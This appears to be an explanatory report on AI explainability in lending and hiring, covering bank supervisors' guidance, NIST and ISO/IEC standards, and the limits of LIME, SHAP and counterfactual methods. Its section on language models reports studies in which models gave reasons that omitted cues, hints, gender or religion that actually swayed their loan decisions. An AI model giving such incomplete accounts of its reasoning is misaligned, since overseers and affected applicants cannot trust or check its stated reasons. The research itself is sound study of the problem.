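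*Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by OSFI, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline prohibits no type of model. The required degree of explainability can vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers, and banks should consider "alternative controls" for black boxes. A bank might limit such a model to small loans, monitor it more closely or set aside capital to cover its mistakes. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* letter reports that OSFI added guidance on explainability after firms asked for more, but the final text sets no minimum. It lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if the model has compensating safeguards *or* if the people responsible for it justify its use, so, as worded, a written justification could replace a safeguard.

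American supervisors ask for less. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replacing guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against breaches of law and unsafe practices. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, alongside benchmarking against other models, as a way to check that a model's design is sound. It also describes comparing predictions with outcomes and monitoring performance over time. A bank could follow the guidance by showing that its network has predicted defaults better than a scorecard for two years, even if nobody knows why.

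*Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examiner guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies said they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request creates no new rules.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, go further and suggest a waiver for some models that are hard to explain. They note that under existing rules an opaque model in an important role gets a high risk rating, so supervisors demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. The waiver would cover a model that falls only somewhat short on explainability and performs "unambiguously and significantly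 better" than simpler ones. In return, a bank using such a model would test repeatedly whether its outputs stay stable, keep people overseeing it, and install circuit breakers that halt it in unexpected conditions. If the model helps to calculate how much capital the bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain exposures or set a minimum for the result.

This bargain assumes that opaque models are more accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the contrary view of OSFI and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict better. Where a scorecard predicts as well, a bank has no reason to ask for a waiver. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not allow the bargain at all for models that banks buy from outside suppliers, and treats such a model as unfit for use if the bank buying it does not fully understand it.

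Testing is a reasonable substitute for the supervisor's purpose, because the bank can count how many borrowers repay and how many default. It works much less well for refusals, because the bank doesn't find out which of the people it turned down would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects everyone with a new job could still have an excellent record on the loans it approves.

### What an examiner can catch

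Regulation B is easier to enforce than the AI Act's requirement that a system be "sufficiently transparent". A refusal triggers the duty, and the lender must give the applicant its reasons by a set deadline. Because the rule lists explanations that are not acceptable, an examiner can find some breaches just by reading the refusal letter. For example, a bank that writes "you did not reach our qualifying score" has broken the rule, however its model works.

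A refusal letter alone cannot show whether a specific reason is true, and Regulation B's section on notices does not require the bank to check the reasons it gives by rerunning the model on altered applications.

The 2023 circular noted that even an accurate reason may be unlawful. An examiner would need the decisions on thousands of applicants to find out whether "type of occupation" was a proxy for sex.

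The supervisors' substitutes do not check the letters either. The kind of waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose would not change the American duty to applicants, and they note that existing model-risk guidelines do not explicitly cover what firms owe to customers. The bank's network could predict defaults accurately and pass every stability test while the separate program that writes its letters named the wrong factors. Comparing predictions with repayments would not reveal the error, because that comparison does not include the letters. Interpretability measures might reveal it, but the US guidance lets a bank choose benchmarking instead.

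## How do NIST and ISO treat explainability as a mark of trustworthy AI?

Laws on credit and hiring leave open much of what makes a good explanation, so companies look to technical standards for the details. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, jointly publish AI standards that companies in many countries use. All three treat explainability as a quality of trustworthy AI, but their documents define it differently, and some of the definitions do not require an explanation to be true.

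### How a voluntary standard acquires force

No general law requires companies to follow these documents, but they gain force when laws and contracts refer to them. When NIST's framework appeared, the law firm Akin Gump predicted that people would use it to judge whether a company's AI was reasonable. Colorado wrote the framework into its AI Act of 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI for important decisions about consumers had to take "reasonable care", and could demonstrate it by running a risk programme consistent with the framework. Records that a company kept to follow NIST's framework could therefore have become evidence in its defence.

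Colorado repealed that law before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The duties dropped include mandatory risk programmes aligned with NIST's framework or with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, according to LawFuel. A 2025 Texas statute offers a defence to some companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

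Buyers can write the same terms into contracts. In April 2026 NIST announced a version of the framework for critical infrastructure such as energy, water and transport. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes one aim as helping operators communicate their requirements to developers. Its examples include control systems with "verifiable performance guarantees" and "transparent, explainable" systems for monitoring compliance. A water company can test a performance guarantee by measuring performance, but it has to agree with the seller on what "explainable" means before it can test whether a system is explainable.

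### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first is validity and reliability, which is the basis for the others. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds for each characteristic to human judgement, so the framework sets no score above which a system counts as explainable.

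NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. According to NIST, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision.

For the woman the bank refused, transparency means learning that a model scored her application and that the bank turned her down. Explainability, in NIST's sense, means learning how the network converted her records into a score. Interpretability means learning that the score estimates her risk of default and that her recent change of job raised it. Refused applicants who ask for an explanation usually want to know why they were refused, which NIST classes as interpretability.

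### Describing the system as a way to manage risk

The framework explicitly bases this characteristic on the assumption that "perceptions of negative risk" stem from people's inability to make sense of a system's output or put it in context. It therefore advises that a company may manage the risk from a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to the user's role and knowledge. The company can often address risks to interpretability by explaining why the system made a particular prediction.

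A clear description of a system can reduce the perceived risk without reducing the actual risk. If the bank's network wrongly marks down everyone who has recently changed jobs, a clear description of it may reassure staff and customers, but the network will still reject the same people. The advice also assumes that somebody knows why the system made its prediction. With a neural network, nobody knows this until a post-hoc method or a research team supplies an explanation, and the framework's section on explainability doesn't address whether that explanation is correct.

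The blogger stresstestingreality, in *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss*, makes a similar complaint while endorsing the framework overall. The blogger argues that opacity is a technical limit which better documentation cannot remove, and notes that many companies rent a frontier model over the internet and have no access to its internals. Such a company could still write a description for every kind of user. The post overstates the case by calling many models inherently uninterpretable, since researchers have worked out parts of some networks. But the complaint doesn't depend on that claim, because a company can't describe reasons that nobody has yet found.

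NIST's advice suits some risks. A recruiter might read a CV score of 38 as a 38% chance that the candidate would do the job well, when it only ranks her against other candidates. One sentence in the manual would remove that risk. NIST also notes that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, which benefits safety as well as reassuring users. But the framework offers the same remedy whether the developer has failed to tell users something or doesn't know it either.

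Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, and that working on the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy. It recognises that a company may have to trade interpretability against privacy or predictive accuracy, and that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without settling it. The chapter also counts it as a benefit that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system", but greater confidence is only a benefit if what people have learned about the system justifies it.

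### Explanation accuracy and knowledge limits

NIST had already published a more demanding account, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312), in 2021. The first principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, and the second requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation. The third, explanation accuracy, requires the explanation to reflect correctly why the system produced the output or how the system works. The fourth, knowledge limits, requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a program that identifies birds should not name a species when given a photograph of an apple.

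An explanation can satisfy the first two principles and still give the wrong reasons. The third principle, explanation accuracy, is separate from the accuracy of the decision, because a bank can be right to refuse a loan and still give the wrong reason. The bank examiner who found a readable list of reasons for every refusal therefore had evidence on only the first two principles. IR 8312 makes explanation accuracy something to check, though it sets no pass mark for it.

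The framework mentions the *Four Principles* only in parentheses, as further reading. Its definitions of explainability and interpretability include neither explanation accuracy nor knowledge limits. A company that works only from the framework's section on explainability may therefore not learn that NIST thought explanations should be accurate.

### What the Measure function asks for

The second part of the framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Explanations come mainly under Measure. In one item, NIST asks the organisation to explain, validate and document the model, and to interpret its output in the context where people will use it. In another, NIST asks the organisation to document any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure.

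For an opaque model, the second item may produce the more useful document. The bank could record that it cannot reliably tell whether SHAP, the method behind its refusal letters, ranks the factors correctly. A supervisor reading this would know what remained unchecked. But the bank could also present SHAP's rankings under the first item, as its explanation of the model, without mentioning this doubt.

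NIST's Playbook, a set of suggestions that accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework, encourages organisations to choose inherently interpretable models where possible. It also suggests asking users and affected people whether they find the explanations accurate and clear. They can judge clarity well, but a rejected applicant who has seen only her own decision letter can't tell whether its explanation is accurate.

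NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the new version was still in progress in August 2026, and it had not appeared by early December. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics involves explainability, so the passage on perceptions of risk could remain unchanged.

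Federal terminology for AI has already changed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, now covers the agency's work on AI. Beyond NIST, an OCC guide for bank examiners (2026) cites an executive order under which "Super Intelligence" covers everything that federal bodies used to call artificial intelligence.

### What ISO and IEC mean by the word

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, sets the basic vocabulary for ISO and IEC's AI standards. It lists explainability as part of trustworthiness, along with robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, fairness and transparency. The standard defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that this should answer the question "why?" without arguing that the system took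 the best course. NIST treats that question as a matter of interpretability instead. A seller who promises an "explainable" system could therefore meet NIST's definition by describing the network's mechanism, and the buyer could object that ISO/IEC 22989 calls for the factors behind each score.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a Technical Specification, a type of publication for subjects that are still developing. It acknowledges that the field's terminology is inconsistent, and it uses "explainability" as an umbrella term without distinguishing it from interpretability. It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

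Under TS 6254, an explanation can express either a "rationale" or a "justification" for a decision. A rationale identifies causes that affected how the system reached the decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not that information actually affected the system.

Suppose the CV screener rejects a candidate because of a career gap. "The job requires a forklift licence and the candidate has none" would be a justification if lacking the licence is enough to reject her, even if the screener never considered licences. The language models in Veldanda's experiment were attempting this kind of explanation when they justified opposite outcomes on the same facts.

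Justifications can be useful. A doctor deciding whether to accept a machine's diagnosis may care more about whether the symptoms support it than about how the network reached it. But the doctor needs to know which kind of explanation the system is giving, because a sound justification is no evidence that the system will be right about the next patient.

| Document | What explainability means | Must the account match what drove the output? |
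|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | A representation of how the system works | The definition does not address this |
| *Four Principles*, 2021 | Reasons that the audience can understand, from a system that stays within its limits | Yes, under the third principle |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | The important factors behind the result, in understandable form | Yes, by implication |
| TS 6254, 2025 | Whatever lets an audience comprehend the system's reasons | No, because a justification is enough |

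### A catalogue of methods for compliance

TS 6254 has an unusually direct purpose. It offers a list of approaches that "stakeholders can use to comply with regulatory requirements", whatever term the regulation uses. ISO/IEC sells it for 204 Swiss francs. It sorts technical approaches into four families:

- Empirical analysis studies the system's behaviour, for example by examining its errors or by ablation, which removes part of a system to see what changes.
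- Post-hoc methods explain either one decision or the model as a whole.
- Inherently interpretable components include models that contain explicit knowledge.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into the system's design, for example by having it generate a rationale alongside its answer.

The document also classifies explanation needs by the audience's expertise and by the completeness and depth of the explanation, and it lists forms such as numbers, pictures, text and examples. This helps developers who would otherwise use the same chart for everyone. A bank also could not call its model inherently interpretable just because it had published the network's weights, since, according to a note in the document, a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

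The objectives are less strict. ISO/IEC gives three examples of what explainability can achieve: finding the causes of an incorrect decision, ensuring that the system decided for the right reasons, and "strengthening the confidence in the system". Work towards either of the first two can reveal faults in the system. The third succeeds only if confidence rises, and a persuasive but false explanation can raise it. The clause on users also lists reassurance about the system's decisions as a typical objective, along with helping users justify their own actions to others. However, TS 6254 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet expectations "in a verifiable way", which reassurance alone would not satisfy.

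For people affected by a decision, TS 6254 also allows an explanation to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. The rationale is that several factors usually influence an output, and a person gains most from hearing about those she can change. For example, a refused loan applicant can pay down her card balances but can't quickly lengthen her time in her job, so the bank might mention only the balances. That could help her, but it could also break the US rule on credit refusals, which forbids lenders to leave out a principal factor.

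One definition lends itself to measurement. "Behavioural accuracy" is the match between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions that the system actually makes. Suppose the CV company explains its screener with a simple rule about relevant experience and checks the rule against 1,000 past CVs, 100 of which contain a career gap of more than a year. The rule predicts the screener's decision for all 900 CVs without a gap and for 40 of the 100 with one:

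*(900 + 40) / 1,000 = 94%*

The company can report 94% even though the explanation is wrong for most of the people the hidden deduction affects. Separate figures for the two groups, 100% and 40%, would expose the problem. NIST's framework mentions breaking down results by data segment only as something that measurements of a system's accuracy "may" include.

### The annex on persuasion

TS 6254 ends with Annex C, "Concerns and limitations". The only detailed indication of the annex's topics comes from the headings in a March 2025 draft. That draft listed confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation and "Abhor a vacuum" under human cognitive biases. A separate part covered "excessive persuasion", including how its effects vary with the audience's expertise, and another covered information overload and trust.

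These draft headings show that the drafters considered false assurance in some form. For instance, a recruiter over-interprets the screener's side panel if he mistakes the three listed factors for everything that influenced the model's output. But the annex is "informative", which in standards means it adds no requirements, so a company can use the catalogue to choose its method and ignore the annex.

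### What a 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which it controls its use of AI. Independent bodies inspect and certify the organisation. Transparency and explainability appear in an annex of objectives that an organisation might adopt, and it may omit listed controls if it justifies the omission.

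A certificate therefore shows that the company's management system meets the standard in the part of the business it covers. This has some value, because a competent auditor should notice if the CV company's policy requires testing every explanation tool before release and the company has never run a test. But the certificate does not show that any particular model is explainable, or that the side panel names the factors behind a score, because the company could be fully following a weak policy on explanations.

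### The missing European standards

European standards could have a stronger legal effect than any of these. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees then has to overcome that presumption.

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, have been preparing standards for the EU AI Act through a joint committee. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and so relates to the duties in Articles 13 and 14. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date, which helped to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Without a published reference to a standard, a provider has to argue directly from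 the wording of the Act that it complies.

BSI's *EN ISO/IEC 22989* (2023), the British edition of the European AI vocabulary standard, is identical to the ISO/IEC text. Its adoption as a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The final standard on transparency could give Article 13 the measure of faithfulness it lacks if it requires providers to test explanations against the model's behaviour. If it requires only instructions and records, a provider with an inaccurate explanation panel could still gain the presumption of conformity by completing its paperwork.

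### One CV screener and six files

Suppose an assessor asks the CV company to show that its screener is explainable, before anyone at the company has noticed the 30-point deduction for career gaps. The company could answer under each document as follows.

| Document | What the company could file | What the assessor could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | A description of the network, with versions for recruiters and applicants and a note on what a score of 38 means | Whether the description leaves out a factor that decides many cases |
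| *Four Principles* | Trials in which staff edited CVs and compared the new scores with the side panel, plus a rule for rejecting unreadable files | How the panel performs on edits that the staff did not try |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | A statement, in the standard's terms, that the panel expresses the important factors | Whether those factors drove the score |
| TS 6254 | A chart matching each audience to a method, and the figure of 94% for behavioural accuracy | That the errors all fall on people with career gaps |
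| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate and the company's policy on explanations | Whether the explanations of this model are accurate |
| European harmonised standards | The company's own argument that it meets Articles 13 and 14, until the Official Journal lists a standard | Whether an authority would accept the argument |

The file for the *Four Principles* comes closest to exposing the fault because it contains an experiment. If the staff happened to add a career gap to a few CVs, they would see the scores fall by 30 points while the panel still listed experience and skills. If they changed only job titles and qualifications, the trials could all succeed without revealing the fault. An assessor able to run the screener could try other edits, but none of the five NIST and ISO/IEC documents gives the assessor a right to that access.

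## Do explanation methods show how a model reached its decision?

The laws and standards described so far mostly let the firm choose the explanation method. A firm with a complex model usually picks LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual explanation, and a firm that uses a language model can ask the model to explain its output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual tools change the inputs, run the model again and record how the output changes. They can show which inputs affected a score, but not how the model calculated it. Researchers study those calculations with methods that examine the model's internals.

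### LIME fits a simple formula around one applicant

LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores for altered copies of an application, and copies that closely resemble the original count more in the fit. The explanation is a list of the formula's largest weights. If the score falls by about one point for each extra thousand of debt, LIME reports a weight near −1 for debt.

The formula holds only near the applicant, and whoever sets up the tool decides how near. Suppose a model deducts 30 points from anyone who owes more than 15,000 and otherwise ignores debt, and an applicant owes 20,000. If the copies owe between 18,000 and 22,000, they all lose the same 30 points, and LIME reports that debt has no effect. If the copies instead owe between 10,000 and 30,000, LIME may rank debt as the most important factor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey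 of such methods, traces many of the methods' failures to hidden choices of this kind.

### SHAP divides up the score

SHAP starts from a reference score, such as the average for all applicants, and divides the gap between it and the applicant's score among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. To find what income contributes, the program fills in the applicant's real values a few at a time, takes the missing ones from the reference group, and records how far the score moves when it adds her income. The answer can depend on which values are already in place, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

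*φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]*

Here *φ(j)* is the contribution of input *j*, *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. The term *v(S)* is the model's average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference group. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*.

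Suppose a credit score adds 1 point per thousand of income and subtracts 1 per thousand of debt. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and debts of 20 thousand scores 10, while the average applicant, with an income of 50 thousand and debts of 10 thousand, scores 40. Replacing the average income with hers lowers the score from 40 to 20 if it is done first, and from 30 to 10 if it is done after replacing the average debt with hers. Her income therefore contributes −20 in either order, and her debt contributes −10.

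The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the model also deducts 10 points from anyone with both an income below 40 and debts above 15. SHAP splits that penalty equally, so the contributions become −25 and −15. The applicant can't tell from these figures that the penalty exists, or that fixing either problem would remove all of it.

SHAP also runs the model on made-up applicants, such as one with this applicant's income and another person's mortgage. An alternative version uses only combinations of values that are likely in the data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same results only when the inputs are statistically independent, which income and debt rarely are.

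### One applicant, two principal reasons

Anyone using SHAP must also choose a reference group. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that, for a simple weighted sum, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its difference from the reference group's average. A bank could compare the same applicant with everyone who applied, or with a group of approved applicants who averaged an income of 32 and debts of 5.

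| Compared with | Reference score | Income contributes | Debt contributes | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (income 50, debt 10) | 40 | −20 | −10 | Income |
| Approved applicants (income 32, debt 5) | 27 | −2 | −15 | Debt |

Both rows are faithful. Each adds up to her score of 10, and neither contains an error an auditor could find. But she would learn from one letter that she should earn more and from the other that she should pay off her debts, and the bank decides which she receives. Under the American commentary on credit refusals, a lender may use either kind of comparison to choose its reason codes. A bank could also pick a comparison for each applicant after seeing the results, unless it had to commit to one beforehand.

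SHAP can expose a serious fault when it uses a sensible comparison group. The CV screener described earlier deducted 30 points for a long career gap, which 10% of candidates had. If the gap were a separate input that simply subtracted points, SHAP would give it a contribution of −27 for a candidate with a gap when comparing them with all candidates (the 30-point deduction minus the 3 points that the average candidate loses). It would give the gap a contribution of zero if it compared that candidate only with others who had gaps.

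### Counterfactuals and the nearest way to a yes

A counterfactual tool typically searches for the "minimal change" to the inputs that would have reversed the model's decision (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*).

If the credit score's pass mark is 25, the applicant needs 15 more points. She could cut her debts from 20 to 5, raise her income from 30 to 45, or earn 5 more and owe 10 less. All three add up to a change of 15, so the tool needs another rule for choosing among them, such as preferring changes to one input. The message also assumes that she can change one input without affecting another. If she raises her income by moving to a new employer, her time in her job falls to zero, and the model may reject her for that.

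Anyone who can rerun the model can check the claim, as with the explanation the European court suggested in the phone-contract case. But the letter gives little information about why debt affects the model's output, and none about how the model assesses other people.

### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often run several of these tools on the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. When practitioners had to say which of two conflicting explanations they would trust, in 86% of answers they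 used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide. Agreement varied by type of data, and on images LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Sarpong and Commey later interpreted this finding differently. They argue that the methods calculate different quantities, so the question of which is correct usually has no answer until somebody says what they want to know. They propose a ten-item checklist on which anyone who publishes such an explanation states the reference group and the other assumptions behind it. This is a good reply to the charge that the methods are broken, but it does not help a regulator whose rule requires only "the main reasons".

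The methods agree more about a model's overall behaviour than about its decisions on individuals. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) used five methods to rank inputs across whole datasets on income and credit, removed the inputs each method ranked highest, and retrained the model to see how much accuracy fell. The fall in accuracy differed too little between methods to matter. An auditor may therefore get a similar answer from any of the five about what generally drives a model, but a refused applicant has less reason to trust an explanation of their own case.

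The same method can also give different reasons for models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana applied SHAP to pairs of such models in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two rankings of inputs differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5). In one example, two models rated the same defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of earlier convictions and the other mainly because of age.

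Two models can reach the same decisions in different ways, so different explanations of those decisions may both be accurate. But if a bank replaces its model with one that refuses the same people, many of them could receive new reasons although nothing about them has changed. Retraining a model can have the same effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random starting points and found that the order of importance was unstable for 23% of input pairs. The problem arises when inputs are correlated, because a model can rely on either of two inputs that carry much the same information.

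### Reruns, near-identical applicants and random weights

Most SHAP programs estimate their results from a random sample of the reference group, because exact calculation is slow. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and reran the program. In one case, a neural network had rejected a loan application with high confidence. The first run attributed the refusal to the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while the next attributed it to savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history.

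Such complete reversals are not typical. With five runs per person and a sample of 100 past cases, the leading reason stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs on two small datasets. On a larger credit dataset, with the same type of neural network, it differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. A more careful way of drawing the sample reduced this to 32.0%. Consistency alone is a poor test of an explanation, because another technique, which replaces the sample with a few typical cases, made the lists of reasons much more consistent even though they often differed from those based on the full reference group.

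A bank can greatly reduce this problem by running the program ten times for each refusal and averaging the results. This would take under two minutes, since one set of 9,000 explanations in the study took about 24 hours on a single processor, or roughly ten seconds each. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across runs. If a bank instead fixes the random seed, the program will produce the same list every time, and an examiner won't be able to see that another seed would have given a different one.

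Explanations can also differ greatly between nearly identical applicants. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites experiments from 2018 in which marginally different inputs produced very different explanations of the same prediction, and attributes this to approximating a complex model with a simple one. The model's own erratic behavior can be another cause. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes people of nearly the same age for whom SHAP gave age a positive contribution in some cases and a negative one in others. SHAP contributions must add up to the model's output, so they cannot stay stable if that output changes sharply between similar inputs. An unstable explanation may therefore accurately describe an erratic model, and an examiner who sees one should investigate both the model and the tool.

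Some methods for explaining image classifiers fail in a different way. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and checked whether the highlighted parts of each picture changed. With some methods, the highlights hardly changed. They mostly traced edges in the picture, and would have looked equally convincing for a network that had learned nothing. Researchers now routinely use this test as a sanity check, and Sarpong and Commey include failures of it in their catalogue.

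LIME and SHAP are less prone to this failure because they are built on the model's outputs, which random weights would change. But they don't show how the model calculates those outputs. Two networks with completely different internal calculations receive identical SHAP values if they give identical outputs for every input, so even a perfect SHAP result describes only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs.

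Someone who wants to conceal a biased model can also manipulate the explanations so that they look harmless.

### What one explanation says about other people

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can conclude about how the model treats anyone else if the bank is honest and calculates everything exactly. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other cases that the decision alone would allow. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

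The reason is that, apart from the overall average, SHAP depends only on the model's output for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can treat those inputs one way and all other inputs in any way at all. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the tree can make exceptions for each one. An ordinary counterfactual has the same weakness, because it shows the model's decision for only one other input. A counterfactual proven to be the nearest one does better, because it guarantees that the model refuses every application closer to the original. But practical tools search for a close case without proving that none is closer.

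SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has limited depth, although the proof does not show how much the recipient then learns. Günther and colleagues add that their results cover only data in tables, and that uninformative explanations can still help a developer find bugs. Trees in real models have limited depth, and a bank usually knows how deep its own are. It should tell the supervisor, because a chart that is informative for a shallow tree can be meaningless for a very deep one. Knowing the depth matters less to an applicant who only wants to know about her own refusal.

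### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model that assesses loans for a bank can write out its reasoning before it decides, so the bank may not need a separate explanation tool. The model produces this text, called a chain of thought, word by word like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it includes everything that affected the decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says such reasoning can be trusted only if each step matters to the answer, the conclusion depends on the steps, and the text is complete enough to predict what the model will do. One check is to replace a statement with its opposite. If the reasoning says "her debts are high" and the model still refuses her after someone changes this to "her debts are low", that step was not a reason for the refusal.

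Early experiments planted a known influence and checked whether the model's stated reasoning mentioned it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models swayed by a biasing cue gave plausible reasons that left it out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that by 2025, models trained specifically to reason still acknowledged relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time, although such models are more faithful than others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that a 2026 evaluation of 12 openly available models found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, and that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show how much models have improved.

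The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which models answered "yes" both when asked if X was greater than Y and when asked if Y was greater than X. At least one of the two chains of reasoning must have supported a false conclusion.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on decisions much closer to those the law covers, including loan decisions on 2,500 synthetic applications. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested attributes that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and the researchers compared the decisions. They flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly but the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

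Five of the seven models approved loans slightly more often for women, by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing gender. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. For two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other, but a supervisor who read only one of the two explanations would have found nothing wrong.

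These effects are small, and the altered applications may have differed in more than one respect. The researchers discarded 42% of the attributes they had considered because of this risk. The test also finds only influences that a person or a model has suggested. When the researchers deliberately gave a model secret biases, they detected 85% of them. They also note that a factor the model doesn't mention may be legitimate. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models.

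A model's stated reasons for the same decision can vary in wording. Veldanda asked five models to explain identical decisions about people with different names, and the paired explanations differed in length by an average of 30 words. That average doesn't indicate which person got the longer explanation, so it cannot show that any group received worse explanations.

Stated reasons still have some value, because the prediction experiments mentioned earlier found that models' explanations help people anticipate their behaviour. But a chain of thought that correctly reports the influence of income and debt can still omit the influence of religion, and a bank will discover this only by changing the religion in the application and running the model again.

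### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

A compliance officer still has to choose a method, and Sovrano and colleagues offer a ranking. They scored ten methods, each of which appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys, from 1 to 5 on seven properties, where 1 means the method lacks the property. They then judged which properties each article of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, which covers the individual's right to an explanation, the results for LIME and SHAP were as follows.

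| Property | LIME | SHAP | Does Article 86 require it, in their reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that mattered | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Omits only inputs that did not matter | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Covers the full rationale | 2 | 3 | No |
| Stays stable for similar cases | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 | Partly, at half weight |
| Uses few inputs | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Gives fine detail | 2 | 3 | No |

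The final score is the average across three groups of required properties (faithfulness, robustness and simplicity), after dividing the marks by 5. SHAP gets 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60, for a total of 0.80, the highest of the ten methods. Sovrano and colleagues do not print a total for LIME, but their formula gives 0.40. A method that lacked every required property would still score 0.20, because the lowest mark is 1.

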